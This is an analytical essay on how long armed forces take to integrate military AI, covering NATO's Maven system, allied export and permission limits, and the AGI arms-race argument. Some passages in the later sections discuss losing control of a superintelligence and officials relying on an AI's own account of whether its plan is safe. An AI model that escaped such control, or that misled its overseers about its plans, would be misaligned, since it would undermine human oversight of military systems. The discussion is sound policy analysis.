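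Fuller use took another year. In August 2025 NATO's Joint Warfare Centre was training staff to bring Maven into the exercises it runs, and more than 50 applications went into service on the system during that year. Janes reported that in March 2026 the command at Brunssum in the Netherlands already had Maven, while the one at Norfolk, Virginia, was waiting for installation to start in April or May. On 22 June the system reached what NATO calls full technical operational capability. NATO's security board also cleared it for the alliance's classified network, and more subordinate headquarters will receive it, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026).

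This milestone means the software met the headquarters' requirements, not that 32 national armies use it. Nobody seems to have published a count of the national units that send it data. AFCEA reported that Colonel Arnel David, who directs NATO's Maven task force, told a conference that AI pointed at only one system does not give "a whole picture". The value of NATO's Maven will therefore depend heavily on what members allow into it.

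Some NATO members are buying the software themselves. On 27 November 2026 Poland signed a five-year contract for Maven worth about $300 million. Defence bodies in Denmark, Finland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden use Maven or other Palantir products, according to Fakti.bg's *Poland signs $300 million deal with Palantir*. Buying from the same supplier as NATO should make it easier for Poland to exchange data with the alliance. But Poland will keep its own servers and encryption keys, so it will still decide what data leaves the country.

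### The March 2025 intelligence pause

In early March 2025, days after a public argument between President Trump and President Zelensky at the White House, the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine. The American company Maxar also suspended Ukraine's access to satellite images supplied through a US government programme. Sharing resumed on 11 March, when Ukraine agreed to an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

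The American government cut off intelligence to Ukraine by withdrawing permission, while the data links and formats still worked. Russian forces retook most of the territory that Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region at about the same time. Their offensive was already under way, so it is hard to say how much the pause contributed. A week is also too short to show how well Ukraine could have replaced American intelligence with its own and Europe's.

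The pause came a month before NATO announced its purchase of Maven. DefenseScoop's report on the contract noted that, between the two events, Trump said of allies who spent too little on defence, "If they don't pay, I'm not going to defend them."

### One supplier or several

Palantir denies that NATO's system has a "kill switch". Poland's defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, says the company will have no remote access to the Polish version, according to Defence24's *Poland turns to Palantir*. If so, neither Palantir nor Washington could easily switch it off or read its data. But Poland would probably still need Palantir for updates when Russia fielded new equipment, and Washington could block those updates because it can stop American companies' exports. Kosiniak-Kamysz said he would have chosen a Polish supplier if one had offered comparable technology, and his ministry is developing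 two systems that might eventually replace Palantir's.

Other governments want to leave Palantir sooner or never adopt it. CNA's *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence*, a Reuters report from November 2026, says that France aims to have its own platform, Arcadia, ready for use in the field by mid-2027. The Netherlands wants a European replacement within two years. Germany has drawn up a shortlist without Palantir, and a person familiar with it said the options should meet about 80 percent of the country's needs within a year. The report also describes new disruptions to Ukraine's access to SpaceX along the entire front, an example of the risk of depending on a single foreign company in wartime.

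These plans could recreate the problem that a shared platform solves. The German arms company Helsing says it could supply its new Clarity software to the brigade in Lithuania within months. The Polish drone's report would then have to pass from Maven to Clarity before it reached the German gun. Lieutenant General Christian Freuding, who heads the German army, said "we always fight in alliances" when he raised this issue at a conference in Berlin.

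Europe probably doesn't need a single supplier to avoid the integration bottleneck. If NATO's members settled on four platforms, connecting every pair would take only six links, or four translators with a common standard. Most of the saving comes from reducing 32 systems to a handful, while going from four to one removes only a few more links and makes every member dependent on the same company and government. Resilience Media's *NATO Deploys Palantir’s AI Warfighting Platform Amid Renewed Push for Interoperability* reports that NATO's Maven has an open architecture, which lets countries add other companies' tools. This would make it easier to mix suppliers, provided that Palantir keeps the connections open.

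### Export rules and frontier models

Permission can also be a problem between the closest allies. AUKUS, a security partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States formed in 2021, is best known for its plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, but it also covers AI. The technical part worked early, in an April 2023 trial in Britain where the three countries exchanged AI models and retrained them while drones were in flight.

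American export rules were a greater obstacle to turning such trials into shared equipment. They cover technical data and advice as well as weapons, so an American engineer might need a licence to help an Australian colleague fix a fault. In September 2024 the United States introduced an exemption that lets approved organisations in the three countries trade most defence technology without individual licences. Companies still have to apply for licences for technologies on an excluded list. The exemption came three years after the partnership began, even though it covers two allies with whom the United States has shared intelligence since the 1940s, so Poland or Japan could expect to wait longer.

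Little is publicly known about how far allied militaries can use the most capable American AI models. NATO's Maven can run any model, and in its announcement NATO named models from the French company Mistral AI and the American company Meta, with others planned. The American version also used Anthropic's Claude. NATO may have wanted a European supplier or models it could keep on its own servers, so this difference does not prove that anyone denied it access to Claude. Mistral and Meta have published the weights of some of their models, and nobody can withdraw a model that a military has already downloaded.

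A formal limit might resemble the controls that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 on exports of advanced AI chips and of the weights of the most powerful closed models. Eighteen close partners got much easier terms, but Poland, a NATO member that hosts American troops, did not. The Trump administration abandoned the controls that May, before companies had to comply with most of them.

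### What allies contribute

Allies can cause delays, but they can also supply complements that the United States lacks. Ukraine, the clearest example, films Russian equipment every day, in snow and under camouflage, which is the kind of imagery that Maven's developers had to gather in a hurry in 2022. Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that an ally can also be in a better place to collect data, and compares what a small country could gain from skill in AI with the influence that Estonia won in NATO through its knowledge of cyber warfare.

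Most entrants in the Pentagon's latest drone competition were Ukrainian firms, and Steckler recommends investing in small foreign firms to speed up American production. But export controls and visas delayed the start of that competition, so waiting for permission can delay the sharing of allied equipment as well as data.

Whether allies speed up or slow down integration depends on the task. If every member has to take part, as in a shared air-defence network, the alliance's integration time *L* is that of its slowest member. If one member can do the job alone and share what it learns, the others can benefit from the fastest member's work. China has fewer allies to wait for, but it may still be learning from Russia's experience in Ukraine.

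## Whether superhuman AI could remove the bottlenecks

Many of the delays that armed forces and their allies face come from work that people do slowly, such as labelling data, writing interfaces and revising doctrine. Premise 4 of the sceptical argument is that more capable AI will not quickly do this work. The history of tanks, radios and guided bombs is weak evidence for that premise, because those technologies could not do any of the work needed to bring them into use.

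### The drop-in worker

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case against the premise in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought that to benefit from the models of the next few years, organisations would have to do a lot of "schlep", or tedious work, to change their workflows and build infrastructure. Later AI would be more like a "drop-in remote worker". It would join an organisation as a new employee does, read the documents and old messages, use the same software as everyone else and spend weeks completing a project independently, so the organisation would not have to redesign itself first. A later chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, adds that an AI laboratory could train one automated researcher and then copy it.

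Aschenbrenner also thought that the schlep of integrating earlier models might take longer than developing the drop-in worker. Organisations would then still be struggling with those models when one that was much easier to integrate arrived, and much of the economic benefit would come suddenly. If he is right, the years the Pentagon has spent on Maven are a poor guide to how long it would need to integrate a superhuman system.

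In a military headquarters, the argument goes, a superhuman AI with an account on the staff's networks would label years of neglected records and write software to connect incompatible databases. It would draft new procedures, test them in thousands of simulated battles and then write the training course. If an official objected to part of the plan, the AI would reply within minutes with evidence and a revised version.

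*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND survey drafted mostly by language models under human direction, describes this as the "rapid diffusion" position. Its supporters expect highly capable AI to adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve its own deployment problems. They also expect competition between companies and between states to add pressure to adopt it. Their opponents reply that regulation, liability, infrastructure and public resistance will delay adoption however capable AI becomes. The RAND team thinks current adoption figures may not settle the dispute, because the supporters are describing systems far more capable than today's.

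The drop-in remote worker could take over any job that needs only a computer, which includes most staff work but not replacing a drone catapult that breaks after 20 launches. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that robotics might take longer, and that regulation could slow the use of AI in fields such as medicine and law. Just as a contractor on a secret programme has to wait for a security clearance, an AI would need someone to decide what it may read before it could start work.

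### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known argument on the other side. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compared AI to electricity and expected its effects to be profound but gradual. They divide the path from a new capability to its effects into four stages and argue that each stage has its own speed limits. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank illustrate the stages with programming. A language model is a new method, and a code editor built on it is a product. Early adoption begins when individuals use the editor to make simple apps, and adaptation might eventually give everyone highly personalised software.

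Narayanan and Kapoor restated the argument in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Some readers disappointed by the model had become more sympathetic to their view. They rejected this support because they expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They wrote that many limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, so AI cannot overcome them by improving its own technical design. They compared this to air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous costs of failing to modernise. They also found that AI often speeds up steps that were not the bottleneck, because earlier software had already made them efficient.

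The argument about technical design is incomplete because a superhuman AI could do more than redesign itself. It could plan the modernisation of an air traffic system, write the contracts and work out how to switch over without closing an airport. This could help if the modernisation has stalled because the agencies lack a good plan, but it may make little difference if they cannot agree on who should pay.

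Narayanan and Kapoor think many limits on AI should remain outside its control, and they call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction". They also concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones.

In 2026 they narrowed their argument. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, had accepted their view of the labour market but not of AI's dangers. They replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that their case about misuse had never depended on slow diffusion, since an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their argument for gradual change therefore applies better to an army reforming its staff than to a small team of hackers.

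### What the bottlenecks consist of

Whether premise 4 holds probably depends on what a bottleneck consists of. A bottleneck may be thinking work, a wait for physical events, a need for someone's permission, a physical limit or an opponent's reactions. Many real bottlenecks combine more than one of these.

Superhuman AI would help most with intellectual work, such as writing software. If an AI took an hour to write and check the software for each of the 49,600 possible links between NATO members' systems in the earlier example, a thousand copies of it would finish in about 50 hours. NATO would then have less need for the common standards that its members spend years negotiating. The AI would still need accurate descriptions of every system, and someone would have to test the links on real equipment.

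AI can shorten a wait for physical events mainly by reducing how many are needed. An AI that found the THAAD interceptor's early defects before launch could have avoided years of failed flights and repairs, but the Army would still have needed successful flights to show that it worked. Aschenbrenner makes a similar argument about AI research, where scarce computing power limits the number of experiments. Colleagues at AI laboratories agreed with him that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments could cut the computing power used on most projects by a factor of three to ten.

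Sean Lavelle, a US Navy officer who has led a software team, concludes in an article for the Modern War Institute that AGI would make ideas plentiful and physical facilities scarce. He wants the United States to build laboratories, test ranges and adaptable factories before AGI arrives. His argument assumes that robots will remain clumsy. If AI also solved robotics, it could operate the factories and help build new ones, although cutting metal and curing concrete would still take time.

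Permission is different because an AI cannot grant it unless someone gives the AI that authority. An AI could write a flawless budget request in an afternoon, but a new programme would normally still have to wait for Congress to fund it. The AI could save officials some of the time they spend reading and drafting, and it might persuade them to hurry. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, and Weisiger doubts that perfect messages for doing so exist. But approving a good plan is not against an official's interests, so persuasion might still speed up approval. Permission is also the bottleneck that people can most easily remove without AI, because whoever made a rule can usually repeal it.

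Superhuman AI cannot remove physical limits, though it may find ways around them. A Tomahawk cruise missile flies at roughly 880 km/h, so it needs more than an hour to reach a target 1,000 km away. If the target is a mobile launcher that leaves after half an hour, the missile arrives too late. An AI could predict where the launcher will go next or keep an armed drone near the launcher's likely hiding places. It could also design a faster missile, but someone would then have to test and build it.

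An opponent's reactions may be the hardest bottleneck to remove, since the opponent can use AI too. The developers of Ukraine's Zvook network need about a week to collect enough recordings of a new Russian drone. A superhuman AI might need only one recording, or might predict the sounds of many possible drones from the physics of their engines and propellers. Russia could then use its own AI to change its drones' sound more often. Both sides would be working much faster, but perhaps neither would be better off. If one side's AI were far superior, however, it might prepare for most of the changes before the enemy thought of them.

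An AI also has to find out how the enemy has reacted. Lavelle compares an AI without modern networks to "a brilliant but blind strategist" who refines solutions to outdated problems. He recommends satellite links that could send data from any flight or patrol to an American data centre within seconds. An enemy would have good reason to jam or destroy those links.

### A ten-year programme

How much time AI could save in a weapons programme depends on how much of the programme is thinking work. A hypothetical ten-year programme might have six years of thinking work and four years of tests, production and training. If AI did the thinking 100 times faster and everything else took as long as before, the six years would shrink to about 22 days, but the programme would still take just over four years.

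The table varies the split. The last column assumes that AI also halves the time needed for everything else, for example by finding faults before the tests.

| Original programme | Thinking 100 times faster | Everything else also halved |
|---|---|---|
| 9 years of thinking, 1 of other work | 1.1 years | 0.6 years |
| 6 years of thinking, 4 of other work | 4.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 3 years of thinking, 7 of other work | 7.0 years | 3.5 years |

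Suppose a project takes six years of thinking and four years of other work. Making the thinking 1,000 times faster instead of 100 would save only about another 20 days, while halving the other work would save two years. Once AI is very fast, making it faster matters much less than whether it can reduce the number of tests, improve factories or teach people more quickly.

Aschenbrenner accepts this logic for AI research. He imagines a million times more research effort but expects progress to become only about ten times faster, which would still be an enormous acceleration, because the automated researchers would have to share limited computing power. He differs from the sceptics mainly in how much progress he thinks AI can get from a scarce input.

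Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of real military programmes in these terms. A planning tool is probably close to the table's top row, and a missile interceptor closer to the bottom. Lavelle writes that AGI could shorten military innovation from decades to weeks. This may be possible for software, but a programme that includes a year of physical work that AI can't shorten would still take at least a year.

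The thought experiment also assumes that each stage waits for the one before it, but stages can overlap. The Army Air Forces modified B-29s while scientists were still building the atomic bomb. A force may need to do some of the physical work only once. If a factory can already make many kinds of drone, the next design will reach the troops sooner. But thinking and testing often alternate, because engineers change a design after each failure. An AI that produced each new design in a minute would then spend most of the programme waiting for the next test.

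### Evidence from software

Software development is close to the top row of the table because it consists mostly of thinking and needs no factory. AI is especially good at it. If AI does not remove the bottlenecks in software development, it is unlikely to remove those in a missile programme.

There is now little doubt that AI can speed up coding. In July 2026, developers used AI to port 535,496 lines of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, to another programming language in 11 days. Ports suit AI unusually well because the old program shows what the new one should do, and developers can compare the two. Armed forces have plenty of old software to modernise, so this speed should be useful to them. The port is weaker evidence that AI could speed up work on new doctrine, because there is no older version known to be right to compare it with.

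Superhuman AI might also create new bottlenecks in checking its work. Suppose it wrote 540,000 lines of code to control a weapon, and a rule required people to read every line. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,700 hours, or 67 working weeks. Forty people could finish in under two weeks, if the force could find 40 who understood the code. An AI could check the code much faster, but the force would need a reason to trust that AI.

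Faster coding has not led to a similar increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose research MIT Sloan summarised in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise correspondingly. Suppose coding became 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changed. Amdahl's law implies that releases would rise by 30 percent if coding originally took about 36 percent of the time needed for a release. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56 percent. This is a rough calculation, because 180 percent is the top of the range and more activity is not quite the same as faster work.

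A similar gap appeared in the war with Iran, where Maven could reportedly process far more targets than American forces struck. The gap should often be wider in the military than in commercial software, because military users may also need training and new software needs approval for classified networks. The gap could narrow as developers reorganise testing and release around faster coding, as factory owners eventually redesigned their buildings for electric motors.

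The AI company Anthropic has unusually few barriers to using AI, because its staff build the model Claude, work mainly on computers and have good reason to want it to succeed. The company says that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May 2026. Yet Anthropic has not found that its progress on AI has doubled in speed for a sustained period. A military with more rules and less expertise should therefore not expect to double its overall pace by giving staff today's models.

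The finding is weaker evidence about superhuman AI. Aschenbrenner predicted that early automated engineers would speed up AI research by only 1.5 to 2 times. He expected at least three times from systems that could automate more than 90 percent of the work, and at least ten times from full automation. Much of the gain would come at the end, when the remaining human tasks no longer delayed the rest. Anthropic's experience so far is compatible with both his forecast and the sceptics' view. The two will become easier to tell apart if AI takes over nearly all the research and progress still fails to accelerate.

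Results from other workplaces are harder to use. *The Deployment Wall* (Costa, 2026) cites research in which about 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots had no measurable effect on profits, but Costa works for an IT services company, which benefits if customers blame deployment rather than the models. People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. Sarma and colleagues describe a trial in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools from early 2025 but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. AI has improved so much since then that the slowdown may have disappeared, but the misjudgement is still a reason to check figures such as the 85 hours Army developers say they saved on a cyber workflow.

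### Bypassing the existing force

A state might not have to integrate superhuman AI into most of its armed forces if a few people could use it to disable the enemy. Cyber operations are the most plausible way to do this. *Situational Awareness* suggests that the first superintelligent systems might give a state a decisive advantage even before they are widely deployed, because their hacking could shut down a military that predates superintelligence.

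Even a superhuman hacker needs a way into each important system, knowledge of how it works and some means of telling whether the attack succeeded. The attacker would usually need conventional forces as well. Disabling an enemy's radars for six hours achieves little unless aircraft are ready to take off, and their readiness is still limited by training, maintenance and supply. Weisiger points out that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, although Russia has had every incentive to use all its cyber weapons against Ukraine. But those attackers were human, and a much more capable AI might do better.

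Defenders would also have AI. In their 2026 reply, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that automated tools have for years been better than unaided people at finding software flaws, and that these tools became a core part of defence. Defenders also have better access to their own systems than attackers do, but they must install each repair. An AI might find a flaw and write the patch within an hour, but a navy might then wait weeks for a chance to install it on a ship at sea. Integration bottlenecks could therefore slow the defence more than the attack and make a cyber bypass more effective.

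The main risk is escalation, because an enemy that suddenly loses contact with its radars or missile bases may assume a nuclear attack has begun. Malicious software can also spread beyond its target, and an attacker may be unable to reuse a hidden flaw once the victim has found it.

A state could also build a new force beside the old one. If it created units that had only ever used drones and planned every operation with AI, it would not have to persuade Apache pilots to work with drones. The German army of the 1930s is a partial precedent, because it had little existing tank doctrine to defend.

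But a new force needs factories. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories that multiply rapidly and produce billions of drones. If such an industry started with 1 percent of the existing arms industry's capacity, it would have to double about 6.6 times to catch up. That would take nearly seven years if it doubled every year, or 20 months if it doubled every three months. The doubling time depends on how quickly robots can put up buildings, make machine tools and connect electricity, and no such industry exists yet to measure.

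Aschenbrenner compares such a force to the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War. He credits the coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years and says it lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. But the coalition had already built its weapons in quantity and trained people to use them, and its laser-guided bombs had first been used in combat 23 years earlier. The example shows how valuable better technology can be once a military has integrated it, but does not show that a state can skip integration.

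In the meantime, the old force would compete with the new one for money, airspace and radio frequencies, and a state that cut the old force too early could be vulnerable for years. A mostly robotic force would also give great power to whoever controlled it. Aschenbrenner warns that a dictator could program robotic soldiers to be perfectly obedient and so remove the danger of a coup.

Finally, leaders can waive approvals, as Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board already has some power to do. If approvals took up one of the four years of other work in the thought experiment, waiving them would shorten the programme from 4.1 years to 3.1, far more than speeding up the thinking further could save. But leaders need the legal authority to do this and must be willing to take the blame if something goes wrong. An American leader cannot waive Poland's right to decide who sees its data.

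Waiving a check saves time, but any fault the check would have found remains. Waivers could be more dangerous with superhuman AI, because the officials who sign them might not understand the plan and might rely on the AI's own account of why the plan is safe. A separate AI might not help if it had the same blind spots. Even people who expect AI to start improving itself rapidly do not assume that it will remove every administrative obstacle. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, advises governments to remove bureaucracy that makes advanced AI unnecessarily difficult to use. If governments start before superhuman AI exists, they will have more time to work out which checks are unnecessary.

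## What slow integration implies for the AGI arms-race argument

How long integration takes matters before anyone builds AGI, because governments have to decide how hard to compete for it. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as quoted in *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024). The case for such a programme depends on the assumption that the first country to build AGI would soon be much stronger in war. If armed forces need years to turn a new AI into fighting power, a lead of a few months may be worth less than it seems.

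### The argument for racing

The argument has three premises, lettered here to keep them apart from the sceptics' four.

- A. The first state to build AGI, or the superhuman AI that may soon follow, will gain a decisive military advantage.
- B. It will gain this advantage before its rivals can catch up.
- C. No state can tolerate a rival having such an advantage.

Therefore a state that could build AGI first should race to do so.

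Aschenbrenner defends all three in *Situational Awareness*. A state that falls behind in hypersonic missiles or stealth can compensate with other weapons, but he thinks superintelligence would outweigh everything else. He expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the coalition's lead over Iraq in 1991, and if AI rapidly improved itself, a few months might be enough. He concedes that "many frictions" could slow this down. He also wants a lead for a largely nonmilitary reason, so that the leading country could pause for some months to make its AI safe.

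In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) take premises A and B seriously but reject the conclusion. They distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its rivals without threatening their nuclear deterrents, from a "strategic monopoly", which would leave those rivals at its mercy. They think the first state to reach superintelligence might keep its advantage for years or indefinitely. But they expect a rival to sabotage the project before it succeeds, by hacking it or attacking its data centres, which are easy to see from space. They propose basing deterrence on this threat.

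Their position shows that the argument needs a fourth premise, that racing is less dangerous than holding back. Slow integration mainly affects premises A and B, because it influences how large the leader's advantage becomes and whether a rival can catch up in the meantime.

### What a head start is worth

If a leader obtains AGI *g* years before its rival and both take *T* years to integrate it, the leader still finishes *g* years earlier.

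The size of the advantage is another matter. Suppose that the benefits build up evenly over *T*. At time *t* the leader has *t*/*T* of the full benefit and the rival has (*t* − *g*)/*T*, so the gap between them is

*g*/*T*.

If one side leads by four months and integration takes five years, the gap is 4/60, or about 7 percent of the full benefit.

The four months are an assumption. Emil Michael's estimate that China is six months to a year behind in AI would make the gap 10 to 20 percent. That estimate is also only a proxy for a lead in AGI, which nobody can measure because AGI does not exist yet. Aschenbrenner fears that Chinese spies could steal a finished model, which would cut the lead to almost nothing.

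Slow integration spreads the advantage over time without reducing the total. Having 7 percent of the full advantage for five years adds up to about the same amount as having all of it for four months. But a country with overwhelming superiority for four months might defeat its enemy, while one with slightly better forces for five years might only get better terms in negotiations.

A gap of 7 percent could still be decisive if the full benefit were enormous. If complete integration doubled a force's effectiveness, the leader would be 1.07 times as strong as its rival after four months. If it made the force 100 times as effective, the leader would be 7.6 times as strong. That ratio would shrink as the rival caught up, falling to 1.07 by the end of year five. Aschenbrenner and the sceptics therefore disagree about how large the eventual benefit would be as well as how quickly it would arrive.

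Assuming even growth probably overstates the leader's advantage in those first months, because a force is usually still sorting its data and finding out what doesn't work, as happened with Maven.

### Benefits that arrive suddenly and AI that keeps improving

The benefits might instead arrive all at once, when the last missing complement is in place. The leader would then gain nothing for five years and hold the full advantage for the next four months. That is long enough for a major campaign, since the one against Iran took 38 days. But the rival would have had almost five years to see the danger coming and respond by hiding its weapons, speeding up its own work or attacking first.

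Katzke and Futerman think that only a very rapid leap in capability would give the first developer of superintelligence a decisive advantage. If gains are gradual, they expect other states to build their own systems and stay roughly level, as Ding's theory of diffusion would also suggest. They acknowledge that a leader might slowly pull away, but think this less likely because rivals would notice early enough to interfere and the technology would spread across borders.

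AI will presumably keep improving as well. Once two forces have good data, secure networks and trained staff, each might be able to install a new model within weeks. Integrating an update would then take less time than the four-month lead, so the leader would have the full benefit of each new model for most of those four months. If the length of the tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, the leader's model would always be able to do tasks twice as long as its rival's.

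The lead could also become more valuable if AI took over AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person, and suppose that overall progress becomes only ten times faster. A four-month lead would then equal 40 months of progress at the old pace. The leader's training schools and shipyards would not automatically speed up, and if they didn't, the leader would accumulate models faster than its forces could learn to use them. This version of the race argument therefore holds only if AI removes its own integration bottlenecks, which the sceptics' fourth premise denies.

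### When one side integrates faster

The two sides are unlikely to need exactly the same amount of time. In the table, the leader always starts four months ahead, and the benefits again build up evenly.

| Leader needs | Rival needs | Who finishes first | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5 years | Leader, by 4 months | Leader ahead by 7% |
| 1 year | 1 year | Leader, by 4 months | Leader ahead by 33% |
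| 5 years | 8 years | Leader, by 3 years 4 months | Leader ahead by 42% |
| 5 years | 4 years | Rival, by 8 months | Rival ahead by 13% |

In the last row, the rival overtakes after 20 months. The rival could cancel a four-month lead just by finishing integration in four years and eight months instead of five. A government that is four months ahead in AI therefore needs to know quite accurately how its rival's integration time compares with its own.

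### How fast China might integrate AI

Most of the public evidence about how long China takes to integrate military AI comes from Chinese documents, not from observing how well Chinese units perform. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, reviewed 130 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and found 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. American officials would recognise many of these obstacles. Chinese experts worried about collecting and managing military data, keeping communications working in an intense war, and building AI that commanders could trust. They also criticised China's sensors, technical standards and testing, and many thought the People's Liberation Army (PLA) was behind the American military.

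Bresnick warns that these authors may not have known about the latest secret work, and that censors may have removed the harshest criticism. Engineers might also exaggerate a problem to get money to solve it.

Newer writings contain similar complaints. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025. Chinese researchers still lacked real-world data, especially for underwater operations and complex air combat, and worried that officers knew too little about AI. The PLA already used the phrase "five incapables" for officers who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make their own decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises.

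Wang and colleagues found reports of Chinese units using AI to manage supplies, but only conceptual discussion of using it for faster combat decisions and cooperation between groups of machines. Secrecy could explain the difference, since an army has more reason to hide a targeting system than a supply system. China displayed uncrewed systems at a parade in September 2025, but that does not show whether units can fight with them.

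The PLA sees AI decision aids partly as a way to make up for some of its officers' weaknesses, according to *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), which examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA sent to suppliers in 2023 and 2024. If the aids work, they would supply something China lacks and could reduce its integration time by more than America's. Terminal guidance already helps average drone pilots in a similar way. But an officer who can't judge a situation alone may also fail to notice when a machine has misjudged it.

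Most of the requests were for small projects, often with deadlines of three to six months. One asked for a way to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. These deadlines are much shorter than the 22 months that an American command may wait for money, but the two aren't directly comparable, because a request to suppliers comes at a later stage than identifying a need, and none of the requests was for a major weapon. The requests also don't show whether the PLA received what it asked for.

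In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*, Ruzic (2026) is more confident that America's rivals are faster. He contrasts Western programmes that take five to ten years with adversaries that adapt in six to 18 months. The comparison is unfair, because the Western figure runs from first concept to deployment, while the adversary figure covers changes made during a conflict. American forces have also adapted quickly, as in Maven's 90-day development cycles. Most of the fast adaptation that Ruzic documents is Russian, and he acknowledges that he has to infer China's methods from outside.

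His main evidence about China is its policy of military-civil fusion, which channels commercial technology into the armed forces. He also argues that a central authority can set common standards and avoid the democratic checks that slow Western purchases. Bresnick, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, suggests instead that centralisation may prevent the PLA from making good use of decision aids. Both could be right. Beijing might equip a brigade quickly, but a captain who has to ask permission before acting gains little from faster advice. Bresnick also doubts that the PLA has enough skilled people, and notes that China still depends on foreign chips for its most advanced AI.

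China might also benefit from slow American integration even if it has not finished its own. Ruzic describes a theory of "dissipative warfare," published in the PLA's official newspaper, which calls for keeping an enemy's military, political and economic systems in growing disorder. He interprets it as a plan to act faster than Western reviews and approvals can respond. One theory in a newspaper does not establish what the PLA would do in a war, but easy, frequent changes of tactics would be a sensible way to exploit an opponent that needs months to approve each update.

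None of this shows whether China would need more or less time than the United States to integrate advanced AI into its military. A one-year error in the estimate for either country would be three times as long as a four-month lead in AI.

### Arguments against racing

Slow integration most simply suggests that a government should put more of its effort into integration. If the United States needs five years to integrate AGI, cutting that to four would add a year to its lead, as much as building AGI a year earlier. Paul Scharre, an analyst at CNAS, takes a related view in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, which treats the institutions that put AI to use as one of four areas of competition, alongside data, computing power and talent.

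Weisiger goes further, arguing that if leaders shared his view that being first brings only a limited advantage, they would have little reason to rush towards AGI in secret or attack a rival that is about to build it. His conclusion does not depend on slow integration, because countermeasures, nuclear deterrence and the need to replace losses would all remain even if a force could integrate AGI in a week. He also expects AI to strengthen well-supplied defences, so a state that came second might still be safe from invasion. This challenges premise C, because falling behind would then be tolerable. It would reassure China or the United States more than a small country with weak forces and no nuclear weapons.

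Aschenbrenner would dispute the part about nuclear deterrence. He thinks superintelligence could locate hidden submarines and missile launchers, sabotage them with tiny drones and intercept any missiles that remained. The political scientist James Fearon makes a strong counterargument in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that an attacker could never test such a strike under real conditions, and that the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random or find other ways to deliver them.

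A disarming strike would have to be extraordinarily reliable. If an attacker had to destroy 300 nuclear weapons and had an independent 99.9 percent chance of destroying each, there would still be a 26 percent chance that at least one survived. In reality the failures might be linked, because one mistaken assumption about the submarines could spoil the attack on all of them. A superhuman AI could run millions of simulations, but they would all contain that mistake. Operational testing is thus a bottleneck for the most decisive use of AGI, and no government can remove it by waiving a rule.

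Katzke and Futerman reject racing even if superintelligence would be decisive. They argue that the more powerful it is, the more reason a rival has to fear its completion, and the worse it would be for its developer to lose control of it. Whoever controlled it could also overpower their own country's democratic institutions. They add that secrecy can't solve the problem, because a rival whose spies can steal the work will keep pace, and one whose spies can't may attack.

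They illustrate the temptation to race with an example. The United States is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one. They assume that a Chinese loss of control and a decisive Chinese advantage would be equally bad for the United States, so a government that cares only about survival accepts the 10 percent risk to avoid the 20 percent one.

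Slow integration can reverse this choice. Suppose that China would also have a 10 percent chance of losing control, and that a superintelligence under its control would give it a decisive advantage with probability *d*. The risk of holding back is then

20% × (0.1 + 0.9*d*).

This exceeds 10 percent only if *d* is above about 44 percent. A government that thought slow integration put the chance of a decisive Chinese advantage below that level would hold back, even without counting the risk that racing starts a war. The calculation ignores AI's economic benefits, which would count in favour of building it.

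Katzke and Futerman hope that both sides can hold back, because they see the race as a trust dilemma, a game in which each player prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. In their illustrative scores, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. So a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Slow integration would raise the score of a state that held back alone above 0, since it would have years to respond. If that score rose above 1, holding back would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

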